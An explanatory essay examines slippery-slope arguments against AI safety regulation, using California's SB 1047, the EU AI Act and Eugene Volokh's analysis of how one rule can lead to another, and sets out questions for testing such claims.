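# Slippery-slope arguments against AI safety regulation

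## What the argument claims and which rules it is aimed at

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill to make the developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued that a small state office with no power to approve models would eventually regulate how people use AI. This was a slippery-slope argument, an objection to a first step on the ground that it makes a worse later step more likely. Opponents of AI safety rules often argue this way, and they are then objecting less to the proposed rule than to what they expect to follow it.

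Ball laid out the steps in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The draft then before the legislature would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive and file safety paperwork from AI companies. In Ball's scenario, the feared catastrophes never come, but the Division's staff still want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions, among the strongest political forces in the state, want something done. The Division has no authority over schooling, but it oversees the models the parents use, so legislators turn to it. Its staff reexamine a company's filings, decide that its assurances fall short, and demand records or press for a lawsuit. At the next session, the legislators reward them with more staff and wider powers. As Ball put it, "regulation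 does not spin out of control on day one". Schools were his example, and he invited readers to substitute any entrenched group that AI threatens. He assumed that such clashes will come within ten or twenty years, perhaps sooner, and that regulators bend to political pressure.

### The parts of the argument

In Ball's version, the first step is the bill, including its Division, and the feared outcome is a regulator that blocks useful AI on behalf of incumbents. The argument also needs the claim that the first step makes this outcome more likely. Without that claim, it is only a complaint about the rule's direct effect, meaning what the rule does by its own terms from the day it applies. Someone who thinks SB 1047's paperwork is too costly is objecting to a direct effect, and whether they are right doesn't depend on any later legislation.

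The argument can be written as a comparison. Call the first step A and the feared outcome B. The objection succeeds if

[P(B given A) − P(B given not A)] × harm of B > net direct benefit of A.

The term people most often forget is P(B given not A), the probability of a harsh rule later if a mild one is refused now. A reader who commented under Ball's essay accepted all of his worries but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader wrote that after some scandal involving AI, politicians with no agency to turn to will panic and pass something new that is broader and worse. This is a reverse slope, the claim that refusing a mild rule now makes a harsh one later more likely. It has the same form as Ball's argument and differs only in which is assumed to be larger, P(B given A) or P(B given not A).

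A much simpler version also circulated. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, described it in *In Support of SB 1047* while the governor was deciding whether to sign the bill. On this view the bill's contents are irrelevant, because once lawmakers accept that people worried about AI catastrophe deserve a hearing, those people will go on to "kill the whole AI industry". Aaronson replied that the same slippery-slope argument would count against any AI regulation. This is a good reply to the simple version, which doesn't explain how the bill would lead to the end of the industry. It is weaker against Ball, who objected to rules on AI models but not to rules on what people do with them. His reason was that one general-purpose model may serve schools, law firms and hospitals, so an office that oversees the model has some influence over all of them.

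Two slope claims recur in these debates. One starts from a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, and ends with developers needing a licence to build software. For example, Ball asked whether the Division might lower its threshold for modified models until it covered nearly every model relevant to teaching or legal services. The other starts from liability, the legal duty to answer for harm done with a model, and ends with no one releasing open models. In April 2024 the economics blog Marginal Revolution published an email from Ball about an early draft, under the title *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*. He warned that the pressure on developers to monitor users and be able to cut them off could make it "nearly impossible to open-source models at the current AI frontier". That is largely a prediction about the rule's direct effect. It becomes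 a slope claim when the speaker concedes that a rule allows open release but expects courts or legislators to prevent it later. Opponents have conflated predictions about direct effects with slope claims, though the two need separate evidence.

### Training compute and open weights

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts as the model works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 such chips running continuously for a year, and reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take about 1,000.

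Lawmakers count operations because the total is a rough guide to what a model can do. As developers add compute, a model's error on its training task falls predictably, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Lower error tends to bring stronger capabilities, and a more capable model does more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails while many people rely on it. Compute is also a practical legal test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. A high threshold also spares small firms, because compute costs money.

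A compute threshold is still a crude guide to risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models above a threshold will be harmless and some below it dangerous, and that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year. Improvements made after the main training run can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using the threshold as a first filter to pick out models for regulators to examine, and leaving the choice of safety measures mostly to finer tests. A capability trigger, which decides coverage by testing what a model can do, tracks risk more closely, but nobody can run the test until the model exists. These limits give the slope argument some support. A fixed number of operations becomes a less accurate measure of risk over time, so somebody must have the power to revise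 it, and opponents fear that the revisions will make the rules stricter.

The other distinction is who holds the trained weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and users send it requests, so it can watch for misuse, refuse a customer or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. (People in these debates mostly say "open-source", a looser term.) The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill from June 2024, describes the trade-off: open release lets independent experts examine a model but also lets people alter it for bad ends, while closed models are harder to abuse but outsiders cannot inspect their inner workings. Any rule that holds a developer responsible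 for what others do with its model weighs more on open release, because the developer has fewer means of preventing the harm.

### From transparency rules to bans

Claims that one rule will lead to a stricter one need some ranking of strictness. The mildest kind is a transparency rule, which obliges developers to publish or report safety plans, tests or incidents and leaves the decision to release with them. California's SB 53, the lighter law that followed SB 1047 in 2025, is mostly of this kind. By the account in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must publish a report on each frontier model before releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within fifteen days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. (Frontier models are the most capable of their time.)

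Under an audit rule, an outside examiner checks that the developer does what it has promised. A liability rule makes the developer legally answerable for harm done with its model, so fear of lawsuits affects its decision whether to release it. Under licensing, a developer needs government approval before it builds or releases a model. Bans are stricter still, and can apply to open release or to training beyond a certain size. In March 2023 the signatories of a widely publicised open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.

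The stricter rules have had real advocates, which bears on whether fear of them is fanciful. OpenAI openly favoured licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, a newsletter essay on the bill, reports that those most alarmed about AI wanted mandatory licences and bans on open frontier models, which went considerably further than SB 1047. Ranking rules by strictness is only approximate, though, because heavy liability can deter a release that a lenient licensing office would have approved. Rules can also expand without becoming stricter, as when a reporting duty written for five companies comes to cover five hundred.

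### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February 2024, and both houses passed it that August after many amendments. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), the final version covered developers who spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model above the compute threshold, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one (training an existing model further on new data). The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The June draft set the threshold for such harm at mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

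Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down the copies it controlled, and write a safety protocol, publishing a redacted version and giving the attorney general a copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm and put safeguards in place. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* also lists a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines, once harm had occurred, of 10 per cent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

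Late amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the office at the centre of Ball's story, and gave enforcement to the attorney general. But another state agency would still update the compute thresholds, a part of the bill that also worried him.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic gave it measured support. Some of the disagreement was about what the text meant. Two days before the governor's decision, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) accused opponents of misdescribing the bill's "kill switch" and the range of developers it covered. Disagreements like these can be settled by reading the bill, and they are not evidence for or against a slippery slope.

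Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). He also thought it might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it targeted (quoted in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, 2026). Both objections concern the bill's direct effect. The second even works against the slope argument, since a legislature that accepted it would write a rule covering more developers. An earlier draft had gone partway, with a clause on models that could be expected to perform as well as those above the threshold, but political pressure had forced it out by the summer, according to *Boiler Wrecks*.

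### The EU AI Act

Slippery-slope arguments against the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, mainly target its chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models released under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

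The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, providers of such models must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and include fining providers and ordering them to restrict or recall a model. A provider must notify the Commission and can face an order afterwards, but it does not need permission to release a model.

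### What the two sides agreed on

In June 2024, California Assembly committee staff responded to the charge that SB 1047 amounted to licensing. They wrote that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI" and did not ban AI above a compute threshold. The denial of licensing was questionable for the draft they were reviewing. From 2028, that draft would have required a developer to get a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before releasing a covered model, and an auditor's refusal would have blocked the release much as a licensing office's would. The denial is accurate for the version that passed, which required a yearly audit instead.

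Ball would not have disputed this. His essay says the Division lacked the authority to approve models, and his argument is about what such an office would become. The two sides could therefore agree on what the bill said about licensing and still disagree about the bill, because Ball was making a forecast. His forecast covers ten to twenty years, so the two years since the veto can show whether the early steps are happening, but they cannot refute him.

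## How to test a claim that one rule will lead to another

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by Eugene Volokh, a law professor then at UCLA, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will make a decision you oppose. It describes the ways this can happen, with examples of each. Volokh rejected both of the responses people tend to have to forecasts like Ball's. Some dismiss them because critical thinking textbooks list the slippery slope as a fallacy, and others treat them as decisive, as if the first step made the last one certain.

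### Neither a fallacy nor a proof

Volokh's definition concerns what other people will do. The person who draws the line between a mild rule and a harsh one today may not be the one who decides later. A common reply to slope arguments, that anyone who can tell the two rules apart today will still be able to tomorrow, may therefore be true without showing that the harsh rule won't follow. A voter who wants gun registration and opposes confiscation has to ask whether other voters, legislators and judges will stop where she would. If a few of them hold the deciding votes, only those few need to go further for confiscation to follow.

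The definition is also about probability, so a slope argument cannot be a proof. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, described a slope as a series of arguments in which accepting the reason for one decision makes people more likely to accept the reason for the next. They stressed that more likely does not mean highly likely, let alone inevitable. According to the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in the Harvard Law Review in 1985 that a slope argument depends on a prediction that the right decision now will raise the chance of a wrong one later, and he thought many such claims were "widely exaggerated". The blog gives the example of the federal power to tax income, which in theory lets Congress set the rate at 100 per cent and wreck the economy. Congress has no incentive to do that, so the income tax doesn't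 put the country on a slope to ruin.

Some critics make a slippery-slope argument against slippery-slope arguments: anyone who accepts one will accept the next, and will end up opposing every change in the law. *Evaluating the Meta-Slope* (Corner and Hahn, 2007) discusses an argument of this kind that the philosopher David Enoch published in 2001. This objection, like Aaronson's reply in the SB 1047 debate, is much weaker against an argument that explains how the step would lead to the outcome, because the same explanation will apply to few other proposals.

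### Weighing the risk

Volokh broke the decision into three questions: how much you like the first step, how much you dislike the feared outcome, and how likely the first step is to lead others to support that outcome. He added in a footnote that a sound analysis should also consider whether refusing the first step would have bad consequences, perhaps including the feared outcome itself. The answers can be used in the comparison set out earlier, where the slippery-slope argument succeeds only if the added risk multiplied by the harm exceeds the first step's net direct benefit.

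Suppose, with invented figures, that a state is considering a rule that makes AI developers report accidents. The rule's benefits exceed its costs by $10 million. Opponents fear that it will lead to licensing, which they think would do $100 million of harm. They put the chance of licensing at 30 per cent if the rule passes and 5 per cent if it fails. The rule therefore raises the chance of licensing by 25 percentage points, which adds an expected harm of $25 million. Since that is more than $10 million, the opponents are right, on these estimates, to vote against the rule even though it would be worth having on its own.

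If an accident has already frightened the public, the chance of licensing might be 25 per cent without the rule and still 30 per cent with it. The rule then adds only 5 points of risk, or $5 million of expected harm, and the same opponents should vote for it. If the public is angry enough that rejecting the rule would raise the chance of licensing to 45 per cent, passing it lowers that chance by 15 points, and the opponents should want the rule more than its direct benefit suggests.

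| Invented case | Chance of licensing with the rule | Chance without the rule | Expected harm the rule adds | Net direct benefit | Opponents of licensing should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule opens the way | 30% | 5% | $25 million | $10 million | oppose it |
| Licensing is likely anyway | 30% | 25% | $5 million | $10 million | support it |
| Refusal provokes licensing | 30% | 45% | −$15 million | $10 million | support it strongly |

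If an opponent says only that there is a 30 per cent chance of licensing after this rule, that figure fits all three rows. The size of the harm matters as much as the probabilities. Someone who thinks licensing would do $30 million of harm should accept the rule even in the first row, where the expected cost falls to $7.5 million. Someone who would welcome licensing should count a higher chance of it as a benefit of the rule. Volokh quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total ban on guns and wrote in 1996 that a ban on assault weapons was useful mainly because it would prepare the public for confiscation.

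Nobody can measure political probabilities to the nearest five percentage points, and people on both sides will pick numbers that suit them. The calculation is still useful because it shows which figures they disagree about.

### When the halfway position is unstable

Volokh begins with a simple model in which slopes don't occur. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no cameras on street lamps, 40 per cent want plain cameras, and 30 per cent want cameras with face recognition and a permanent archive of the recordings. Voters at each extreme prefer plain cameras to the other extreme. The middle group can therefore vote with the third group to install cameras, then with the first group to block face recognition and the archive. As long as people's opinions stay fixed, the moderates can take the first step without risking the second.

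The model fails if some voters like the halfway position least, and cost is one reason they might. In a cost-lowering slope, the first step makes the later one cheaper, which wins over people who objected only to the price. Volokh's example uses a different mix of voters. A fifth want no cameras, a fifth want only plain cameras, and three-fifths want the full system. Installing cameras is expensive, and 30 per cent of the voters in the last two groups would vote against any cameras for that reason. He assumes that changing the law takes about 55 per cent of the vote.

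| Bloc | Share of voters | Votes for plain cameras at the start | Votes for the full system at the start | Votes for the full system once cameras are up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want no cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Want plain cameras only | 20% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Want the full system | 60% | 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 56% | 42% | 60% |

At the start, the full system would get 42 per cent of the vote and fail, while plain cameras get 56 per cent and pass. A few years later, someone proposes adding face recognition and an archive to the cameras the city already owns. The 18 per cent who wanted the full system but thought it too expensive now vote for it, and it passes with 60 per cent, though no voter has changed their opinion of surveillance. The cameras would not have been approved without the 14 per cent who wanted only plain cameras, and those voters end up with the outcome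 they like least.

A first step can reduce legal and political obstacles to later steps, as well as make them less expensive. Volokh's main example is gun registration. A government that doesn't know who owns guns would have to search every home to confiscate them, which would be expensive, unpopular and, in the United States, unconstitutional. Once owners have registered, the police have a list of addresses, and a judge might accept registration as grounds for a search warrant. Confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. He suggests asking whether a first step would give the government information, tools, experience or legal powers that make later steps easier. A reporting rule for AI developers could provide any of these.

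An enforcement-need slope starts with a rule that people break. Volokh imagines a country where marijuana is legal and passing a law takes 55 per cent of the vote. Half the voters would support a strictly enforced ban, so it can't pass, but a leniently enforced ban passes with 60 per cent. People then ignore it. A fifth of all voters had wanted marijuana to stay legal but think contempt for the law is worse than a mildly unwise law. They now back strict enforcement, which passes with 60 per cent. Only half the voters would support making marijuana legal again, so the strict ban stays, though it could not have passed at the outset.

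Voters may also find the halfway position unfair. Volokh's example of an equality slope is a proposal to give parents vouchers for private schools but exclude religious schools. Some voters would prefer no vouchers, but if vouchers exist, they would rather include religious schools than discriminate against them. As with marijuana, a proposal to fund every school would fail at first but pass once the narrower programme was in place. Courts can also remove the halfway position without another vote. If a legislature bans picketing outside homes but exempts labour disputes, judges applying free-speech law will probably strike down the whole ban, because it treats speakers differently according to what they say.

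In an administration-cost slope, a complicated rule gives way to another because it is hard to apply. By Volokh's account, the Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to American free-speech protection, partly because the justices found the test for obscenity so hard to apply. Abolishing the exception would have reduced regulation. Lawmakers can replace a complicated rule with a looser or a stricter one, so an opponent who says the rule won't last still has to explain why they would choose a stricter one.

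### When the first step changes minds or power

In an attitude-altering slope, the first step changes voters' opinions, whereas in the cases so far it changed only the options they were choosing between. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed the police to record, without a warrant, the telephone numbers a person dialled. In 2001, when Congress debated letting investigators track e-mail addresses and websites in a similar way, people argued about whether websites were like telephone numbers, and few asked whether the 1979 decision had been right. The court had relied partly on telephone customers knowing that the company kept records for billing. That reason would have counted against treating the internet the same way, but by 2001 it had dropped out of the debate.

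People may take a law as evidence that what it restricts is dangerous, and this can be reasonable. Volokh's example is someone who knows nothing about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, and infers that it is dangerous because Congress banned it, presumably after consulting experts. He expects this effect to be strongest when people have no firm opinions, the subject is complicated, and the public trusts the lawmakers, though he calls these conjectures unproven. The first two conditions hold for much AI regulation. Opinions can also shift because the first step makes the next one look moderate. In an experiment Volokh cites, people split evenly on whether a cheap camera or a mid-priced one was the better deal. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, people favoured the mid-priced one over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. People may also credit a law with an improvement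 that had other causes, such as a fall in crime as the population ages, and ask for more laws like it.

A small-change slope relies on people not paying attention. Volokh's example is a ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own one, and nobody claims that the ban would do much to prevent crime or weaken gun rights, so most voters leave the matter to politicians, officials or whoever cares most. Reporters lose interest too, because the sixth or seventh small change is hardly news. Together, the changes can add up to something that voters would have rejected as a single proposal. The mechanism favours whichever side has more committed supporters or the backing of respected institutions. It combines easily with the enforcement problem, since a legislator can present a broader rule as closing a loophole in the old one.

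A first step can also change who has power. If Congress legalised marijuana sales and banned advertising, the new industry would have the money and the motive to lobby against the advertising ban. A new government programme creates staff and beneficiaries who want it to grow, and Ball expected the Frontier Model Division to behave this way. Volokh calls this a political-power slope, and he shows that it can happen even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half don't and favour it by 75 to 25. The ban loses, with 52.5 per cent against. The legislature then requires costly safety training for new buyers, and over the years fewer people take up guns, until owners are 40 per cent of the electorate. Each group still splits the same way, but the ban now wins with 53 per cent.

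Political momentum depends on how strong a movement looks. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer declared that the National Rifle Association's hold on Congress was broken. Legislators rarely know how many votes an issue will cost them, so they use a lobby's recent defeats to judge how much they need to fear it. Activists and donors make similar judgments and put their effort into fights that now look winnable. A compromise in which each side gives something up creates much less momentum, because neither side looks like the winner.

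Volokh thinks the mechanisms that apply vary from case to case. He lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation, but finds only two fairly plausible, both of which involve registration lowering the costs of confiscation. His vote shares are invented, like the dollar figures in the reporting example. He shows that slopes can happen among reasonable voters, but not how often they do. He says his analysis "cries out for empirical research", including studies of cases where a slope seemed likely and no slide followed.

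### Vague words and moving boundaries

A first step can also lead to another because a rule's wording is vague. Rizzo and Whitman draw on the philosopher Douglas Walton, who sorted slippery slopes into those based on vague terms, those based on precedent, those based on cause and effect, and those that combine all three. The classic example of a vague term is "heap". Taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, so by repeating the step you can argue that a single grain is a heap. The conclusion is clearly wrong, but it is hard to say at which grain the heap disappears. Lawyers face the same problem with terms such as "terminally ill".

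Even people who see the distinction clearly may not hold to it. Volokh quotes Schauer's comparison with smokers who are trying to quit and so keep no cigarettes in the house. People writing a rule may likewise expect moments when they will be unable or unwilling to apply a distinction they now understand. Courts can also widen a principle in good faith, because each new case looks much like the last. American judges at first protected political advocacy unless it created a "clear and present danger" of serious harm. In 1948 the Supreme Court extended this protection to entertainment, partly because the line between politics and entertainment was too hard to draw. It later extended the protection to most sexual material. This kind of slope matters more for liability, where courts decide case by case, than for a numerical threshold.

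Psychologists have tested how such boundaries move. *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) reports an experiment in which 60 psychology students read about an invented dispute in Finland. In the story, the government gives land protected status, which bans building houses on it, if it contains an "unusually high number" of species of large animals. The students saw that places with 114 and 149 species had failed to qualify and that places with 224 and 259 had qualified. One group also saw that a place with 218 species had qualified, while the other group saw that a place with 194 had. Both groups then decided whether a new place with 179 species should qualify.

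Of the 15 students told that a place with 194 species had qualified, 11 said that the new place, with 179, should qualify too. None of the 15 told that the successful place had 218 species said so. The students seem to have judged the new place by the example closest to it in number of species. The number 179 is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218. Accepting one borderline case had therefore extended the category far enough to include another.

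The other 30 students instead judged an argument in which the housing association had no great objection to protecting the first place but feared that this would lead to protecting the one with 179 species. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated it 4 on average when the first place had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. The higher rating came in the version where the other students had actually slid. Even so, with an average of only 4, most of them were evidently not persuaded.

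In his doctoral thesis, *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, Corner (2008) tested whether the same person would change their mind. He asked 40 students whether to extend the category to the place with 179 species, first after seeing the successful place with 218 and again after seeing one with 194. Only a minority said yes the first time, but half did the second time, including everyone who had said yes before. The shift is large for one extra example, but it is not automatic, since half still refused.

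He also tried a version without numbers. Inhabitants of an imaginary island were sorting crimes into those that carry at least 20 years in prison and those that carry less. The 52 students judged an argument that putting one type of assault in the lighter category would lead the islanders to put assault with a gun there too. They rated the argument 5.0 out of 10 when the first type was assault with a knife, and 2.7 when it was assault without a weapon. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports later experiments in which people's confidence in putting two cases in the same category predicted how strong they thought the slope argument was. This relationship depended on how similar the two cases were.

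Students also responded to probability and harm, the two things that ought to matter. In 2006 Corner and colleagues gave students short arguments on subjects such as legalising voluntary euthanasia, and varied how likely and how bad the predicted result was. When Corner repeated the experiment with 76 students, they gave arguments with likely outcomes an average rating of 5.8, and those with unlikely outcomes 4.4. Arguments with very bad outcomes averaged 5.8, and those with milder outcomes 4.5.

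The participants in these experiments were students judging invented cases, with nothing at stake and no lobbyists, deadlines or opposing party. The experiments support the claim that accepting one case makes similar cases easier to accept, and they show that people notice this when they weigh a slope argument. They don't show how often legislatures behave the same way. The Finnish rule also had no stated minimum, so the students had to infer one from past decisions. A statute that sets a threshold at 10^26 operations leaves no such doubt about which models it covers, but the law is still vague if officials may revise the figure or if it uses words such as "reasonable" or "critical harm".

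### What fear of the next step costs

If most voters think gun registration is a good policy on its own, but it fails because some of them fear it will lead to confiscation, the public goes without a rule that a majority wanted. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. The voters who blocked the rule may have acted sensibly, given what they expected other people to do, but everyone who wanted registration and no more is worse off than they could have been.

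Voters also have little time to study which mechanism might apply, and they know less about future proposals than the groups promoting the current one. Volokh therefore thinks it can be rational to judge a proposal partly by who supports it. He describes an "ad hominem heuristic", by which a voter who dislikes the feared outcome opposes even modest proposals from groups that want it, unless the proposal is clearly very good. He admits that this habit could be bad for politics, since it rewards people for attacking a proposal's supporters instead of discussing its contents. According to Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *And the Next Thing You Know*, a 2016 study by Haigh and others found that people's judgments of slope arguments depended partly on who was making them.

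A voter who fears licensing and applies the heuristic to SB 1047 would oppose the bill, because some of those most alarmed about AI wanted mandatory licences. That is some evidence of what they would ask for next, but weaker evidence of what a legislature would give them, especially when large companies are lobbying against them. Most laws have some supporters who would like to go further, so a voter who always applied the heuristic would oppose most of them.

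Volokh's remedies all work by making the feared outcome less likely, so that people who support only the first step can safely vote for it. For example, if courts recognised a constitutional right to own guns that ruled out a total ban but allowed lesser controls, some gun owners would stop fearing registration. He sees the American Bill of Rights similarly, as an assurance to people who worried that a small federal government would grow into a powerful one. The government did grow, but he thinks the Constitution probably slowed its growth. Judges can also help by allowing legislatures to treat similar cases differently, since courts are then less likely to undo a compromise.

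Legislators can build other protections into the first step. A city could buy cameras that don't work with face-recognition software, which keeps the later step expensive. A proposal can include something for each side, such as a new gun control law and the repeal of an old one, so that neither side gains momentum. People who fear that officials will exaggerate a law's success can insist on an evaluation method before they agree to pass it, while they can still bargain. Volokh is less sure about promises. Interest groups might agree to stop at the first step, but a later legislature can ignore the agreement. A judge who writes that a decision should go no further may have little influence on judges who want to extend it.

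### Five questions to ask of any slope claim

Volokh ends his article with two newspaper reports about smoking in Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 the vice-chairwoman of the local health commission said there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places, because the commission was concerned with minors buying cigarettes from machines. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The reports establish only that one event came before the other. Five questions help to decide whether the first step contributed to the second, and they apply equally to compute thresholds, reporting duties, liability rules and the gradual release of AI systems.

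1. Is it a slope or a direct effect? Restricting cigarette machines did not stop anyone smoking in a restaurant, so the worry in 1993 was about a slope. If the feared result would follow from the rule as written, the evidence to look at is the text and what people do to comply with it.

2. Which mechanism? In Princeton, residents might have ignored a minor rule about machines and then another minor rule, or the commission's early success might have encouraged campaigners. Each explanation predicts something that a historian could look for, such as a series of small restrictions in between or a growing campaign. A person who can't name any mechanism has given no reason to think that the first step matters.

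3. Did the later step use the first one's machinery? By machinery I mean the office, data, definitions or legal powers that the first step created. The same commission adopted the smoking ban, but it existed before the dispute over machines, so the question is whether that dispute gave it anything it used in 2000. A shared definition or database is good evidence of a cost-lowering slope. Its absence doesn't rule out a change in attitudes or momentum, though anyone claiming one of those needs other evidence, such as legislators citing the earlier law as their reason.

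4. Would it have come anyway? The best comparison is with similar towns that never restricted cigarette machines. If they banned smoking in restaurants at about the same time, Princeton's earlier concern with machines probably made little difference. It also helps to check whether anyone had proposed the later rule before the first step, and whether some outside event, such as a disaster or new medical findings, explains the timing.

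5. What could stop it? Courts, vetoes, elections, organised opponents and preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter, can all block a later step. An opponent of the first step should say why these would fail. A rule that must pass two chambers and survive a governor's veto is less likely to follow from any first step than one that a single commission can adopt at a meeting.

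## The opponents' case: early AI rules lead to licences and closed models

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". The surrounding passage is about speech, not AI regulation in general. Andreessen was attacking pressure on AI companies to stop their systems producing hate speech and misinformation, and he drew on a decade of similar fights over social media. He argued that once a framework exists for restricting even the worst content, government agencies and pressure groups will demand ever more restrictions. In Volokh's terms, this argument combines political power with momentum. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that he gave no specific example of censorship going too far in AI.

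The passage doesn't mention training compute or permission to build a model. Other writers argued, mostly between mid-2023 and the veto of SB 1047, that safety rules will end in licences and closed models. They had different worries, and none set out the whole argument.

### Who asked for licensing

Senators have proposed the kind of licensing that opponents fear. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at a Senate hearing on AI. According to *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, senators raised the idea of licensing powerful AI systems, enforced by a new federal agency, and the witnesses partly agreed. One of them, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, suggested a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether drugs may go on sale.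 That September Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the hearing, published a framework for legislation that included licensing by an independent body.

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper proposing safety standards for the most capable models. They listed ways to enforce the standards, including a supervisory authority that could punish breaches and a licence for releasing frontier models, perhaps even for developing them. They also thought it might be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show release was safe. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, licensing appealed to its supporters because, if the harm from advanced AI could be severe, a rule that applies only after the harm, such as liability, may come too late.

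Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, reviewed the white paper to find its weaknesses, and his review became the fullest early statement of the opponents' case. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he wrote that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors.

These proposals show that influential people wanted licensing, and a voter using Volokh's ad hominem heuristic would count that against milder rules with the same backers. The proposals are weaker evidence that a mild rule makes licensing more likely, because their advocates asked for licensing outright before any state had passed a reporting requirement for frontier models, and might have kept asking whether or not one passed. OpenAI, the company most closely associated with licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 a year later.

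Some people who rejected licensing still wanted a regulator. The Brookings commentary *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but recommended a dedicated agency to develop and enforce AI standards. Dean Ball thinks the problems begin with such an agency.

### From a reporting duty to a licence

Put together from the opponents' various texts, the claim about compute thresholds has four links:

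1. A reporting duty creates an agency.
2. The agency gains power over the definition of a covered model.
3. Cheaper compute brings smaller firms under the definition.
4. Reporting turns into asking permission.

SB 1047 as introduced would have created the Frontier Model Division. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) summarised the bill that April as establishing "a state entity to oversee the development of these models". In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball argued that the division would have too little work even if the risks were real. If someone used AI to cripple a water plant, for example, the FBI and the state attorney general would take over. In his view, the division's staff would therefore look for something else to police, which leads to his story about schools.

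Other opponents objected to the Division's funding and board. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter to his readers, that an unelected board of five could set standards and charge developers fees, which would make it a good target for lobbying. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that Ball later joined, argued in May 2024 that agencies funded by fees from the industry they regulate are less accountable to voters and easier to capture. All of these are slippery-slope arguments about political power.

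In a letter to Senator Wiener on 2 August 2024, Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024), complained about the bill as it then stood. From January 2027, the firm said, the Division could change the thresholds that defined which models were covered, without any "requirements or guardrails" on how it did so. California Assembly committee staff had been more reassuring, saying that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train and that only new legislation could change that figure.

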